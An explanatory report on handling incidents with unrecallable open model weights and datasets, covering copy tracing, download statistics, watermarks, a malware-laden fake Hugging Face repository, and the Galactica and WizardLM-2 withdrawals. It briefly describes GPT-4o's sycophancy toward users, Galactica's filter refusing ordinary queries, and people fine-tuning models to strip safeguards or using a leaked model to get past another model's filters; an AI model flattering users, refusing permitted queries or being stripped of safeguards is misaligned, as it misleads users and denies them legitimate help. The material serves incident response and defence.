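# Responding to an incident when released AI model weights or datasets cannot be recalled

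## What withdrawal and recall can mean for weights and datasets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an artificial intelligence (AI) model work. A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other examples used to derive those numbers. Both are computer files (called artifacts here), and many developers publish them for other people to download, study and build on. Sometimes an artifact proves harmful, illegal or defective after publication, or one meant to stay private leaks. The developer can stop offering it, but dealing with the copies that other people already have is much harder. How much anyone can do about them depends mainly on where they are.

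### The files and where they circulate

Model weights are much easier to copy than to make. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips. Its roughly 117 billion weights are stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file that fits on a portable drive, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model's file is 12.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has either file can run and alter the model without an OpenAI account or a connection to OpenAI's servers.

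An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from open-source models in the stricter sense, whose developers also publish the training code and data. When something goes wrong, someone who has only the weights can change the model by training it further, but cannot rebuild it from the start with the offending data left out.

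Much of the downloading happens on model hubs, sites where many parties publish models and datasets. Hugging Face, the best known, hosts over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets according to its *Hub documentation*, and Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. A developer's official download page is often on a hub where strangers have also uploaded copies.

Some developers require people to request access before downloading a model, and Hugging Face calls these models "gated". According to Llama's Hugging Face instructions, a person who wants one of Meta's models must sign in, fill in personal details, accept the license and wait, possibly for a few days, for approval. Gating gives the developer a list of people to warn if a problem emerges later, but it does not stop them from passing the file on.

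People pass on files as mirrors or derivatives. A mirror is a copy of the artifact that someone other than the developer offers for download. A derivative is a new model or dataset made from the artifact. People make derivatives by training a model further on their own examples (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or filtering a dataset down to the part they want. A model trained on a dataset is also a derivative of that dataset, and it keeps working if the dataset disappears.

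### Withdrawal, takedown and recall

Withdrawal means that the developer stops offering the weights or dataset. Copies already taken are unaffected. In a takedown, a site that hosts a copy removes it, usually after a notice or under the site's own rules. Recall is the more ambitious aim of getting existing copies returned, deleted or disabled.

The word "recall" comes from physical products, and the comparison is only partly helpful. A car maker that recalls cars with bad brakes knows how many it built, and a car in the repair shop is off the road. A developer that releases a file doesn't know how many copies exist, and a holder who deletes one copy may have another, which outsiders can't check.

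Companies sometimes speak of recall when they mean switching off a service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that day, Anthropic disabled both for every customer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the grounds for "recalling a commercial model" that hundreds of millions of people could use. The term fits the effect, since customers had never held the weights and lost all access to the models when the service stopped. The shutdown was also reversible, and Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic began restoring access after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

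Developers have less control over model weights and datasets as copies spread further, and it helps to think of this in four layers.

- **The developer's hosted service.** The weights stay on machines that the developer runs or rents, and users send requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The developer can change the model between one request and the next, or switch it off. Withdrawal here achieves everything that a recall would. Datasets seldom have this layer, because people who want a dataset generally want the files.
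- **The developer's own download page.** The developer decides whether the file stays up, who may fetch it and on what terms. That power covers future downloads only.
- **Copies on other sites.** Mirrors and published derivatives are in the hands of whoever runs the site. The developer can ask for a takedown, and the host can refuse. On a peer-to-peer network, where users send files directly to one another, there may be no host to ask.
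- **Private copies and their derivatives.** These sit on laptops, company servers and rented cloud machines. The developer usually does not know who has them. In NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of a US government report on open weights, the agency notes that changes to a model are hard to monitor unless the person who made them uploads the result.

One model can belong to several layers at once. If a company downloads an open-weight model and serves it to its own customers, the company can shut off that service, but the original developer cannot.

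### Corrections that need a hosted model

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams gave the fullest early account of how to respond to a dangerous model after release. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity, where a team prepares a plan, watches for trouble, acts, and then restores service and reviews what happened. For the acting stage, they listed five kinds of correction: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. They discussed rolling back to an earlier version under shutdown, and advised pulling earlier versions as well if it is unclear that going back would solve the problem.

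O'Brien and colleagues did not describe their tools in terms of layers, but matching the tools to the layers above shows how many depend on the hosted service.

| Correction | What the developer does | Layer it needs | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access for an approved list | Hosted service | Gating can refuse new downloads; earlier holders keep their copies |
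| Limiting frequency | Caps prompts per hour, calls to other software, or the number of users and applications | Hosted service | Nothing |
| Limiting capabilities or features | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, stops users fine-tuning it, retrains it to remove a dangerous ability | Hosted service | A corrected version or an add-on filter, which holders may ignore |
| Restricting uses | Bans high-stakes applications, limits the model's access to outside tools | Hosted service, for enforcement | License terms, with little sight of who breaks them |
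| Rolling back | Returns all users to an earlier version | Hosted service | The earlier version goes back on the download page; nobody has to switch |
| Shutting down | Removes the model from the market, cuts the power, destroys the files | Hosted service | Withdrawal from the download page; the developer can destroy only its own files |

O'Brien and colleagues say in their abstract that their work does not apply to open-source models such as BLOOM or Llama 2, for which they call the restrictions "largely unenforceable". Their first recommendation to developers is to keep control over access to the model, and to take care when partner organizations hold the weights.

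One of their invented scenarios illustrates the same point. A company's most powerful model leaks, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the safety filters of a second company's more capable hosted model. The hosted model starts to give out dangerous biological information. The second company shuts down its own model, obtains a copy of the leaked one and trains its defenses against it. Nobody in the scenario does anything to the leaked weights, and the toolkit has no tool for doing so.

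In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use two OpenAI releases to draw the contrast. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and going along with their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install, delete or agree to anything.

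OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b a few months later. Casper and colleagues wrote that the release "was not reversible", and that people were by then downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They compare what OpenAI could do in each case, and do not report that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like the one in GPT-4o. One team may download the same file many times, so the download count does not show how many people or teams have a copy, but the difference in what OpenAI could do does not depend on the exact number. On the day of release, OpenAI had said that if attackers fine-tuned the model to get around its refusals, the company would be unable to add further mitigations or revoke access.

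### How irreversible a release is

Few dispute that released weights cannot feasibly be recalled. NTIA concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights, and treated this as an ordinary property of digital data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists the inability to rescind access among five distinctive properties of open-weight models. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself, takes the same view in a framework it produced with the research group Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

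Withdrawing a model can still limit access to it, even though its release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues say that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, but that removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get it if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Most people who cannot find a file in a few minutes probably give up, but Bengio and colleagues give no figure for how many the barrier stops, so their claim is best taken as a reasonable judgment about effort.

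Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps direct misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. A private copy is of limited use to somebody with a laptop. But Tse and colleagues also note that a capable team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result, and after that ordinary users need only download it. This is a good reason to watch for derivatives as closely as for exact copies.

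Fixes have the same problem as removals. The operator of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. With open weights, as Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both observe, an update works only where the people who built on the model adopt it. Tse and colleagues therefore look to the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining means of control. Their framework offers no recall procedure for a developer who concludes after release that a model was too dangerous to publish, so the response has to come from those sites and companies.

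Many holders of open weights would not want developers to be able to recall them. Open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines and depend less on a few suppliers. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in one evening in June 2026 because of an order addressed to the company, whereas a business running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept working. For the same reason, a developer cannot recall released weights even when it has a good reason to.

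### Four kinds of incident

The right response also depends on what has gone wrong.

A leak spreads weights that the developer meant to keep private or share only with selected people. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the standard example. Withdrawal does almost nothing here because there is no open download page to close, so the developer has to turn at once to copies on other people's sites. The developer can at least tell hosts that it never authorized any public copies. Leaks of closed models may be more serious, since Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could circulate without any of the mitigations that accompany an open release. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

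A defective release is one that the developer intended but that worked badly, such as Galactica, a language model that Meta pulled after three days. Few holders want to keep a broken tool, so a warning and a reissue (a corrected version that replaces the withdrawn one) can help a good deal, as long as holders hear about it and the new version does not break what they have built.

When a released artifact contains illegal content, anyone holding a copy may have a legal problem, as was the case after researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B. This gives holders and hosts a reason to delete the artifact even if they feel no goodwill toward the developer. Illegal content also makes the warning harder to write, because a notice that identifies the illegal entries too precisely can help people find them. Deleting a dataset, however, does not affect models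 already trained on it.

Sometimes the original model is sound, but someone else makes a harmful derivative from it. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Withdrawing the original would deny it to new users with ordinary purposes and leave the derivative available. The original developer does not distribute the derivative and may never have heard of it, so the decision to remove it falls to the hub that hosts it. Tse and colleagues note that the original license's restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload derivatives under new names, so the license gives the hub only weak grounds for removal.

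## Finding the copies and warning the people who hold them

Before a developer can request takedowns or warn anyone, it has to work out where the copies are and who has them. It can start with the download count on the model's own hub page, which is public and quick to check. But that count measures requests to a server, and the number of holders can be much lower or much higher.

### What a download count measures

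Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder that may contain dozens of files. To avoid counting one download dozens of times, it counts requests for only certain "query files" in each repository. By default these are small description files such as config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Every request for one of them adds to the count, including HEAD requests, which retrieve a file's details but not the file itself. Programs often send HEAD requests to check that a stored copy is up to date, so a machine that has had the weights for months can keep adding to the count.

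Hugging Face counts downloads differently for other kinds of file. GGUF is a format for models that people run on their own machines, often in several compressed sizes. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so a person who copies a repository with ten of them adds ten downloads. For datasets, all files that one IP address fetches within five minutes count as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted only people who loaded a dataset through its own software library, not those who fetched the files by hand, so an older dataset's total may leave out some early holders.

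Models can have uncounted downloads too. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the hub was not counting downloads of a model made by direct link or through the hub's own Python tool. The publisher then added a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model, and the hub did count requests for that file.

The all-time download totals can also fall. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) gives daily readings for three popular models whose totals dropped by 3.6% to 10.4% between June 8 and June 13. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 1.7 million downloads. Hugging Face staff replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it. Anyone handling an incident should save dated readings from the first hour, because the total may be lower a week later.

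Machines make many of the downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says that automated test systems, bots and repeated downloads inflate counts, especially for small models. For example, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) notes that vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M during its software tests, though hardly anyone uses that model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day, but a disproportionate share of downloads still went to models from before 2023. They attribute this to outdated software that loads the same models repeatedly. "Likes" are harder to generate by accident because a signed-in user has to click a button, but they are no substitute for download counts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a correlation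 of only 0.36 between a model's downloads and its likes.

The following example uses invented figures to show how large the gap can be. Suppose a model's page shows 1,000,000 downloads after 30 days.

| Who made the requests | Requests counted | Counted once per user per day | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 automated test systems, 50 requests a day each | 600,000 | 12,000 | 400 |
| 200 companies whose servers make 40 requests a day | 240,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
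| 20,000 people who made five requests in one day | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 60,000 people who made one request | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **98,000** | **80,600** |

Here a million downloads means about 80,600 holders. Some of the test systems probably delete the file after each run, which would lower the number further. Counting each user once a day, as Longpre and colleagues did, gives a figure close to the number of holders, but the public counter does not count this way.

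The count can also be far too low. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once, run it for many people on its own machines and never return to the hub. Cloud services keep stored copies for their customers, and some people get models from other hubs such as ModelScope. In the example, one of the 60,000 people who made a single request could have compressed the model and published a version that became more popular than the original.

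Many people download a model from a group that has converted or compressed it, not from its developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, more than any original developer, including DeepSeek with 9.6%. Those downloads appear on the converters' pages, so a developer that checks only its own page could overlook most of the people running its model.

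### Logs, user lists and declared links

Developers can pay for better data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily download figures for each repository, which still count the same user repeatedly, and a costlier add-on that exports a record of each request. The record gives the time, the type of request, the country and region, the software used, and a scrambled code for the user's account, or for the internet address if the user had not signed in. A developer can then discard HEAD requests and estimate how many distinct accounts and addresses fetched the weights, but cannot turn the codes back into names. The number of distinct codes only approximates the number of users, because people in an office may share one address and one person may use several. Hugging Face has to set up the export specially, so it is hard to obtain during an incident.

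The add-on also covers only an organization's own repositories, so the developer gets no records for pages where other people publish copies. For years, publishers have wanted to know more about who uses their models. In *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked who was using his team's model, which had a million downloads, because people had asked him and he didn't know. He was told that Hugging Face, for privacy reasons, did not log which user downloaded which model.

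A company may also have trouble finding out whether its own staff downloaded a bad model. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes an administrators' page that shows how much data each member downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories the data came from. The company would have to search its own disks and network records.

Gated access produces a list of names, but few downloads are gated. According to Longpre and colleagues, models that required users to accept conditions or share their details made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. The list also includes people who were approved but never downloaded the file, and leaves out everyone who got it from an approved user.

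The easiest way to find derivatives is to check what uploaders declare. A model's Hugging Face page can carry a base_model tag naming the model it was derived from, and Lambert and Brand used these tags to count fine-tuned versions of about 1,500 leading models. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged to run on personal machines. Those exclusions make sense for measuring which models developers build on, but a search for every copy should include both groups, because repackaged versions are the original model in another format and an obscure upload may spread later.

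Uploaders can leave the tag blank or fill it in wrongly. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record the origins and other details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the hub's own information often lacked them. Their data cover only models still public at the time of collection. When an uploader deletes a derivative, its page and the record of its declared parent disappear too, so it is worth saving both before asking for a takedown.

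Torrents spread files over peer-to-peer networks, so no central server keeps a log of downloads. An investigator who joins a torrent can list the internet addresses taking part at that moment. The list leaves out people who finished and left, and it shows the relay's address for anyone using a relay service. It can show that a leak is still spreading, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people have the file.

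### Recognizing a copy that nobody declared

The easiest way to identify an exact copy is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. If an unknown upload's hash matches that of the original weights, it is practically always the same file, whatever the uploader named it. Searching by hash is fast, and hubs can also use it to catch re-uploads.

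Searching by hash won't find a copy once someone has changed the file, even if the model behaves the same. Converting the weights to another format or splitting them into smaller files produces new hashes. So does quantization, the usual form of compression, which stores each weight less precisely. Many people download converted versions, so a search by hash alone would miss a large share of the copies in circulation.

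The next step is to compare the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with weights that do not correspond, even if they learned from similar data. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the two models' weights still correspond. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use this evidence to check whether two models were trained independently, and a method by Horwitz and colleagues that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone. Testing one pair of models takes little computing power.

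They also list the limits of these methods. A merged model, made by averaging several others, has more than one parent, but existing methods mostly assume one, and they don't measure how much each parent contributed. Distilled models are even harder to trace. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers, and the new model may have a different structure, so that its weights can't be matched to the original's. Someone can also alter a model deliberately to hide its origin.

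If the suspect model is available only through a hosted service, the investigator cannot inspect its weights. The investigator can instead send the same inputs to it and the original model, then check whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. According to Casper and colleagues, Kuditipudi and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that works without access to the weights and may also help when the models have different structures.

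#### Marks planted before release

A developer can make copies of a model easier to recognize by planting a fingerprint, or watermark, before it publishes the weights. Some schemes use software that adds a hidden pattern to the text as the model generates it, but anyone running the model can switch that software off. More durable schemes change the weights. The developer may train the model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and look for it later.

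A mark can also identify a single copy. The developer gives each approved recipient a slightly different version and records who got which. If the model turns up on a public site, the mark shows whose copy leaked. It does not show who has downloaded the leaked copy since, or whether the recipient leaked it on purpose or had it stolen. Recipients who compare their versions may be able to find the differences and obscure them. Each version also has its own hash, so the developer must record every hash to be able to search for exact copies later.

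A 2025 evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, suggests that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing less important weights). People make all of these changes for innocent reasons. Some identifying marks in the weights have held up well against attempts to remove them, but they remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of changes. Researchers have no standard test of how well marks survive such combinations, so a developer cannot rank the schemes by a common detection rate.

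Tse and colleagues think that watermarks and family-tree methods are worthwhile because they make anonymous misuse harder and help to trace a model after an incident, although someone can defeat both with some effort. That seems right for leaks by careless people but optimistic for skilled ones. Few developers seem to have such marks ready. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. Some developers may use marks without saying so, but for most models already in circulation, investigators will probably have to rely on hashes and comparisons of weights.

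#### Searching a whole hub

Researchers have proposed mapping every public model and its relatives so that anyone could look up a model's descendants. Casper and colleagues regard this as infeasible with current methods and infrastructure. They say those methods would need millions of comparisons to map a hub the size of Hugging Face, and that the map would then need updating for perhaps thousands of new uploads a day.

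The search is easier when the investigator is looking for copies of one known original. The description file in each repository usually gives the model's type and size, so a program can discard models with a different structure and test only the rest. This method misses distilled models and some merged ones, but it should find most ordinary fine-tuned versions whose uploaders left the tag blank.

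Errors matter more in a broad search than in a test of one pair. In another invented example, 20,000 models have the right structure and 500 of them descend from the original. A test that catches 90% of true descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 450 correct matches and 195 false ones, so about 30% of the flagged models would be unrelated to the incident. An investigator should check each match by hand before accusing an uploader or asking a hub to remove anything.

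### Ways of warning holders

The simplest warning is a notice at the top of the original page. It reaches newcomers and people who come back to read the documentation, but not someone who downloaded the file last year and hasn't returned, or who got a compressed version from another page. If the files are removed, as when a dataset is retired, the page has to stay up for the notice to be seen.

Removing a file can alert people whose automated systems download it without anyone reading the notices. If a test system downloads the model every day, removal will break it and an engineer will probably investigate, so a clear notice at the old address is useful. A server with a stored copy will keep running, and its operator may not notice the removal.

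Messages to registered users are better targeted. The developer of a gated model can write to everyone it approved, explain the fault and ask them to warn their colleagues. The developer of an ungated model has no addresses, since even the detailed Hugging Face logs identify users only by scrambled codes. It can still contact the people who publish popular conversions and fine-tuned versions, because their accounts are public. A few dozen such messages may lead to warnings on pages with more readers than the original model's page, though holders still have to act on them.

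A security advisory is a public report that describes a threat, lists its signs and tells affected people what to do. The signs, known as indicators of compromise, include file hashes and the internet addresses that malicious software contacts. Security teams load them into monitoring tools and search old network records for matches. This can find affected machines even if their users never saw the warning and nobody knows who downloaded the file. It works much less well for people at home, who have no security team and may learn of the problem only from the news.

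Advisories work best for malicious code, because it leaves traces when it runs, such as connections to suspicious addresses. A defective model, such as one that gives bad medical advice, makes no such connections, but its developer can still publish the file names and hashes of every affected version so that companies can search their disks for copies.

### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

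In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Somebody then uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and it rose to first place on the hub's list of trending repositories. The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it on May 7 and published an advisory the same day, while the repository was still up. Hugging Face had removed the repository by May 8, when HiddenLayer updated the advisory, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

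The uploader had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file called start.bat or loader.py. The loader first ran decoy code that looked like a model starting up. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command led to further downloads and finally to an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other valuable data for the attacker. The attack worked only on Windows, because the hidden step failed silently on Linux and macOS.

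Because the command came from an outside site, the attacker could change what victims received without changing the repository. Removing the repository cut off the main way to reach new victims, but the programs it fetched were on servers that Hugging Face did not control. HiddenLayer therefore advised companies to block those addresses on their own networks.

#### Was the download count real?

The repository logged about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer judged that both numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns. In 504 of them, the name was a first name, a last name and three digits, and in the other 153 it was an adjective, a noun and four digits.

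HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, so the evidence that they were faked is indirect. Whoever arranged the fake likes had the same reason to fake downloads, since both helped the repository look trustworthy. Faking them would also have been easy, because 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is about four requests a second, which one ordinary computer can send. Under Hugging Face's published rules, a request can count as a download without fetching any weights. Some of the downloads were probably genuine, because a high place on the trending list attracts real people.

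The 244,000 figure does not show how many machines were infected. A person could become a victim only by downloading the files and running one of them on Windows, and HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people did. News reports that lead with the figure therefore risk giving the wrong impression of the damage. Publishing the warning as widely as if every download were genuine is still reasonable, because nobody can tell the genuine downloaders from the fake ones.

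#### Finding the related repositories

HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24, nearly two weeks earlier. Their names suggested popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and most were presented as GGUF conversions. Many people routinely download these conversions from strangers, so the names would not have looked odd.

All six repositories contained a loader that did almost the same thing as the one in the fake Privacy Filter but had a different hash, so a search for the first loader's hash would have missed them. They were linked to the fake Privacy Filter because both loaders fetched their commands from the same web address, and because some suspicious accounts had liked the fake Privacy Filter and followed the other uploader. HiddenLayer listed both hashes, the shared address and all six repositories, so people who had never heard of the fake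 Privacy Filter could check whether they had downloaded one of the others.

#### What downloaders still had to do

Deleting the repository from a computer did not help anyone who had already run it, because the infostealer took saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack created a scheduled task to launch the program with full system privileges and deleted the task seconds later, so a victim who looked for it the next day would probably have found nothing.

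In the first version of its advisory, HiddenLayer told people who had run the files on Windows to assume the machine was compromised, disconnect it from sensitive networks, replace the passwords and keys stored on it, and run a full security scan. In the update, it told them to wipe the machine and reinstall the operating system instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from the machine before doing so.

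After isolating the machine, they had to replace every password, access key and login token stored on it. They also had to end their open browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account without a password or a second login check. People with cryptocurrency had to move it to a new wallet created on a clean device.

The order of these steps was important. Anyone who read only the first version might have changed their passwords on the infected computer, which the update warned against. HiddenLayer published the stricter advice within a day, but on a separate page of its site, and readers who had already acted on the first version had no particular reason to look for an update. The Hacker News (2026) covered the attack the following week.

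## Deciding what the developer should withdraw

While the search for copies goes on, the developer has to decide what to do with the demo and download page it still controls. It can close the demo, delete the files, restrict who may download them, or leave everything up with a warning. It can also combine these, for example by closing the demo and leaving the files up.

### What speaks for each choice

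A demo is a website where visitors can try a model without installing anything. Closing one takes minutes and cuts off everyone who relied on it, and the developer can reopen it after a repair.

Deleting the files goes further. New users can no longer get the model from the official page, and the developer stops distributing something it believes to be harmful, which may matter to it even if mirrors exist. But deletion also shuts out people with good reasons to want the files. As Tse and colleagues point out, some research into how models work internally requires the weights, and outsiders use open weights to check a developer's claims against what a model does. Both groups will be especially keen to examine a model that has just gone wrong.

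Deletion can also destroy evidence and break software that fetches files from the page. Before removing anything, the developer should save the files and their hashes, along with any documentation, earlier versions and users' reports of faults on the model's page. Suspected illegal images are an exception, because keeping a copy may itself be a crime.

Another drawback of withdrawal is publicity, especially if people hear of a deletion beforehand. When the model hub Civitai announced that it would ban models imitating real people, users organized on Discord to archive those models. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

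Restricting access lets researchers keep getting the files while turning casual visitors away. However, someone has to review the applications, and automated systems that download the files anonymously will fail until their owners get approval. Restricting access also achieves little if an unrestricted copy is easy to find online.

A warning takes the least effort and does not break anything that relies on the released model or dataset. It suits faults that a careful user can work around, such as poor performance in one language. It is a weak response when the harm falls on someone other than the user, since a notice that the model can make abusive images will not deter a person who wants to make them.

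### Galactica

The Papers with Code team at Meta built Galactica, a family of language models for scientific work, in five sizes from 125 million to 120 billion weights. They trained the models on 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes and other texts. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the largest model scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, while Google's PaLM, more than four times the size, scored 8.8%.

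Meta released Galactica's weights and a public demo on November 15, 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that day that a user could type in some text and Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

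Scientists soon found that many of the demo's references were false. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that it credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on several subjects and wrote: "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." The psychologist Gary Marcus judged that 85% of a Wikipedia-style article about him was incorrect. Other people got the demo to write authoritative-sounding text from racist prompts. Yet a content filter refused queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" and reminded users that this was "a scientific language model", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

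Meta closed the Galactica demo on Thursday, November 17. It said publicly that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce the results. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that anyone could still use the model's code.

Meta closed the Galactica demo but left the weights on Hugging Face, where they were still available in July 2026. The *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page then showed 701 downloads in the previous month, some of them probably automated. The license forbids commercial use, and the documentation warns that the model often produces fabricated information and should not be used in production without safeguards.

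#### Which harms closing the demo could stop

Some of Galactica's faults came from the way Meta had set up the demo. Ross Taylor, who led the project, later said in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. He said this improved the general writing but made the citations less accurate. The clumsy filter was also part of the demo, so Meta could remove both problems completely by closing the site.

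Closing the web demo also removed the easy way to use the model. At the usual precision, the largest model's weights take up about 240 gigabytes of memory, which in 2022 required several expensive data-center processors. Most of the demo's users were never going to arrange that, so students who might have trusted a false summary and pranksters looking for an offensive screenshot mostly lost access.

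After Meta closed the Galactica demo, LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He meant this as a jibe at the critics, but it fairly describes what the closure achieved. Anyone determined to mass-produce fake papers could still run the model with 6.7 billion weights, which needs only about 13 gigabytes, on a high-end home graphics card without the demo's filter. Meta also couldn't do anything about text that people had already generated and saved.

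Closing the demo probably had a negligible effect on the total amount of plausible false text. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had the same tendency to invent facts and a year later had 100 million weekly users (VentureBeat, 2023). Meta could not have foreseen this when it closed the demo, and it was responsible only for its own website.

#### The critics and LeCun's reply

Critics worried that Galactica would cause harm beyond its website. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported Black's argument that the model's text would get into real scientific submissions because it was grammatical and hard to detect. Researchers would then receive citations for papers they never wrote, and later authors would copy the false references. He thought a notice about possible errors was not enough. Marcus expected a huge increase in misinformation. The linguist Emily Bender objected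 to the whole approach, arguing that language models contain information about how words are distributed but have no access to truth.

LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product or a substitute for thinking, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car. He argued that real articles would still contain new science, even if their authors had used Galactica to help write them.

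The comparison works for mistakes the user can easily catch. An expert can look up a suspicious reference in a minute, but a newcomer reading a subtly wrong summary may have no reason to check it. On launch day, LeCun also promised a whole paper with references, which encouraged people to expect much more than an assistant.

If the main danger was a flood of fake science, however, the critics' argument would also have justified withdrawing the weights, which remained available after the demo closed. LeCun's argument would have justified keeping the demo open. Meta's decision to close only the demo makes most sense if its purpose was narrower. Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that the purpose was to make sure people "were not misled into using it". She added that she still got many requests for the model. Her explanation may be incomplete, since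 Taylor told Lambert there was a story behind the closure that he might not be free to tell.

In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the research but said he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened. Taylor came to a similar view, writing in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023) that his overstretched team of eight had released the demo "without checks", relying on four disclaimers about false output. The disclaimers did not prevent the backlash, which is some evidence against relying on warnings. The evidence is limited because the people who complained had recognized that the output was false, and nobody counted the users who were fooled.

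### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and the company deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. They had made its largest version by fine-tuning Mistral AI's open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B. In an apology the next day, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it was unfamiliar with the new release process, had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test (a check for abusive or offensive output), and was completing the test quickly. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

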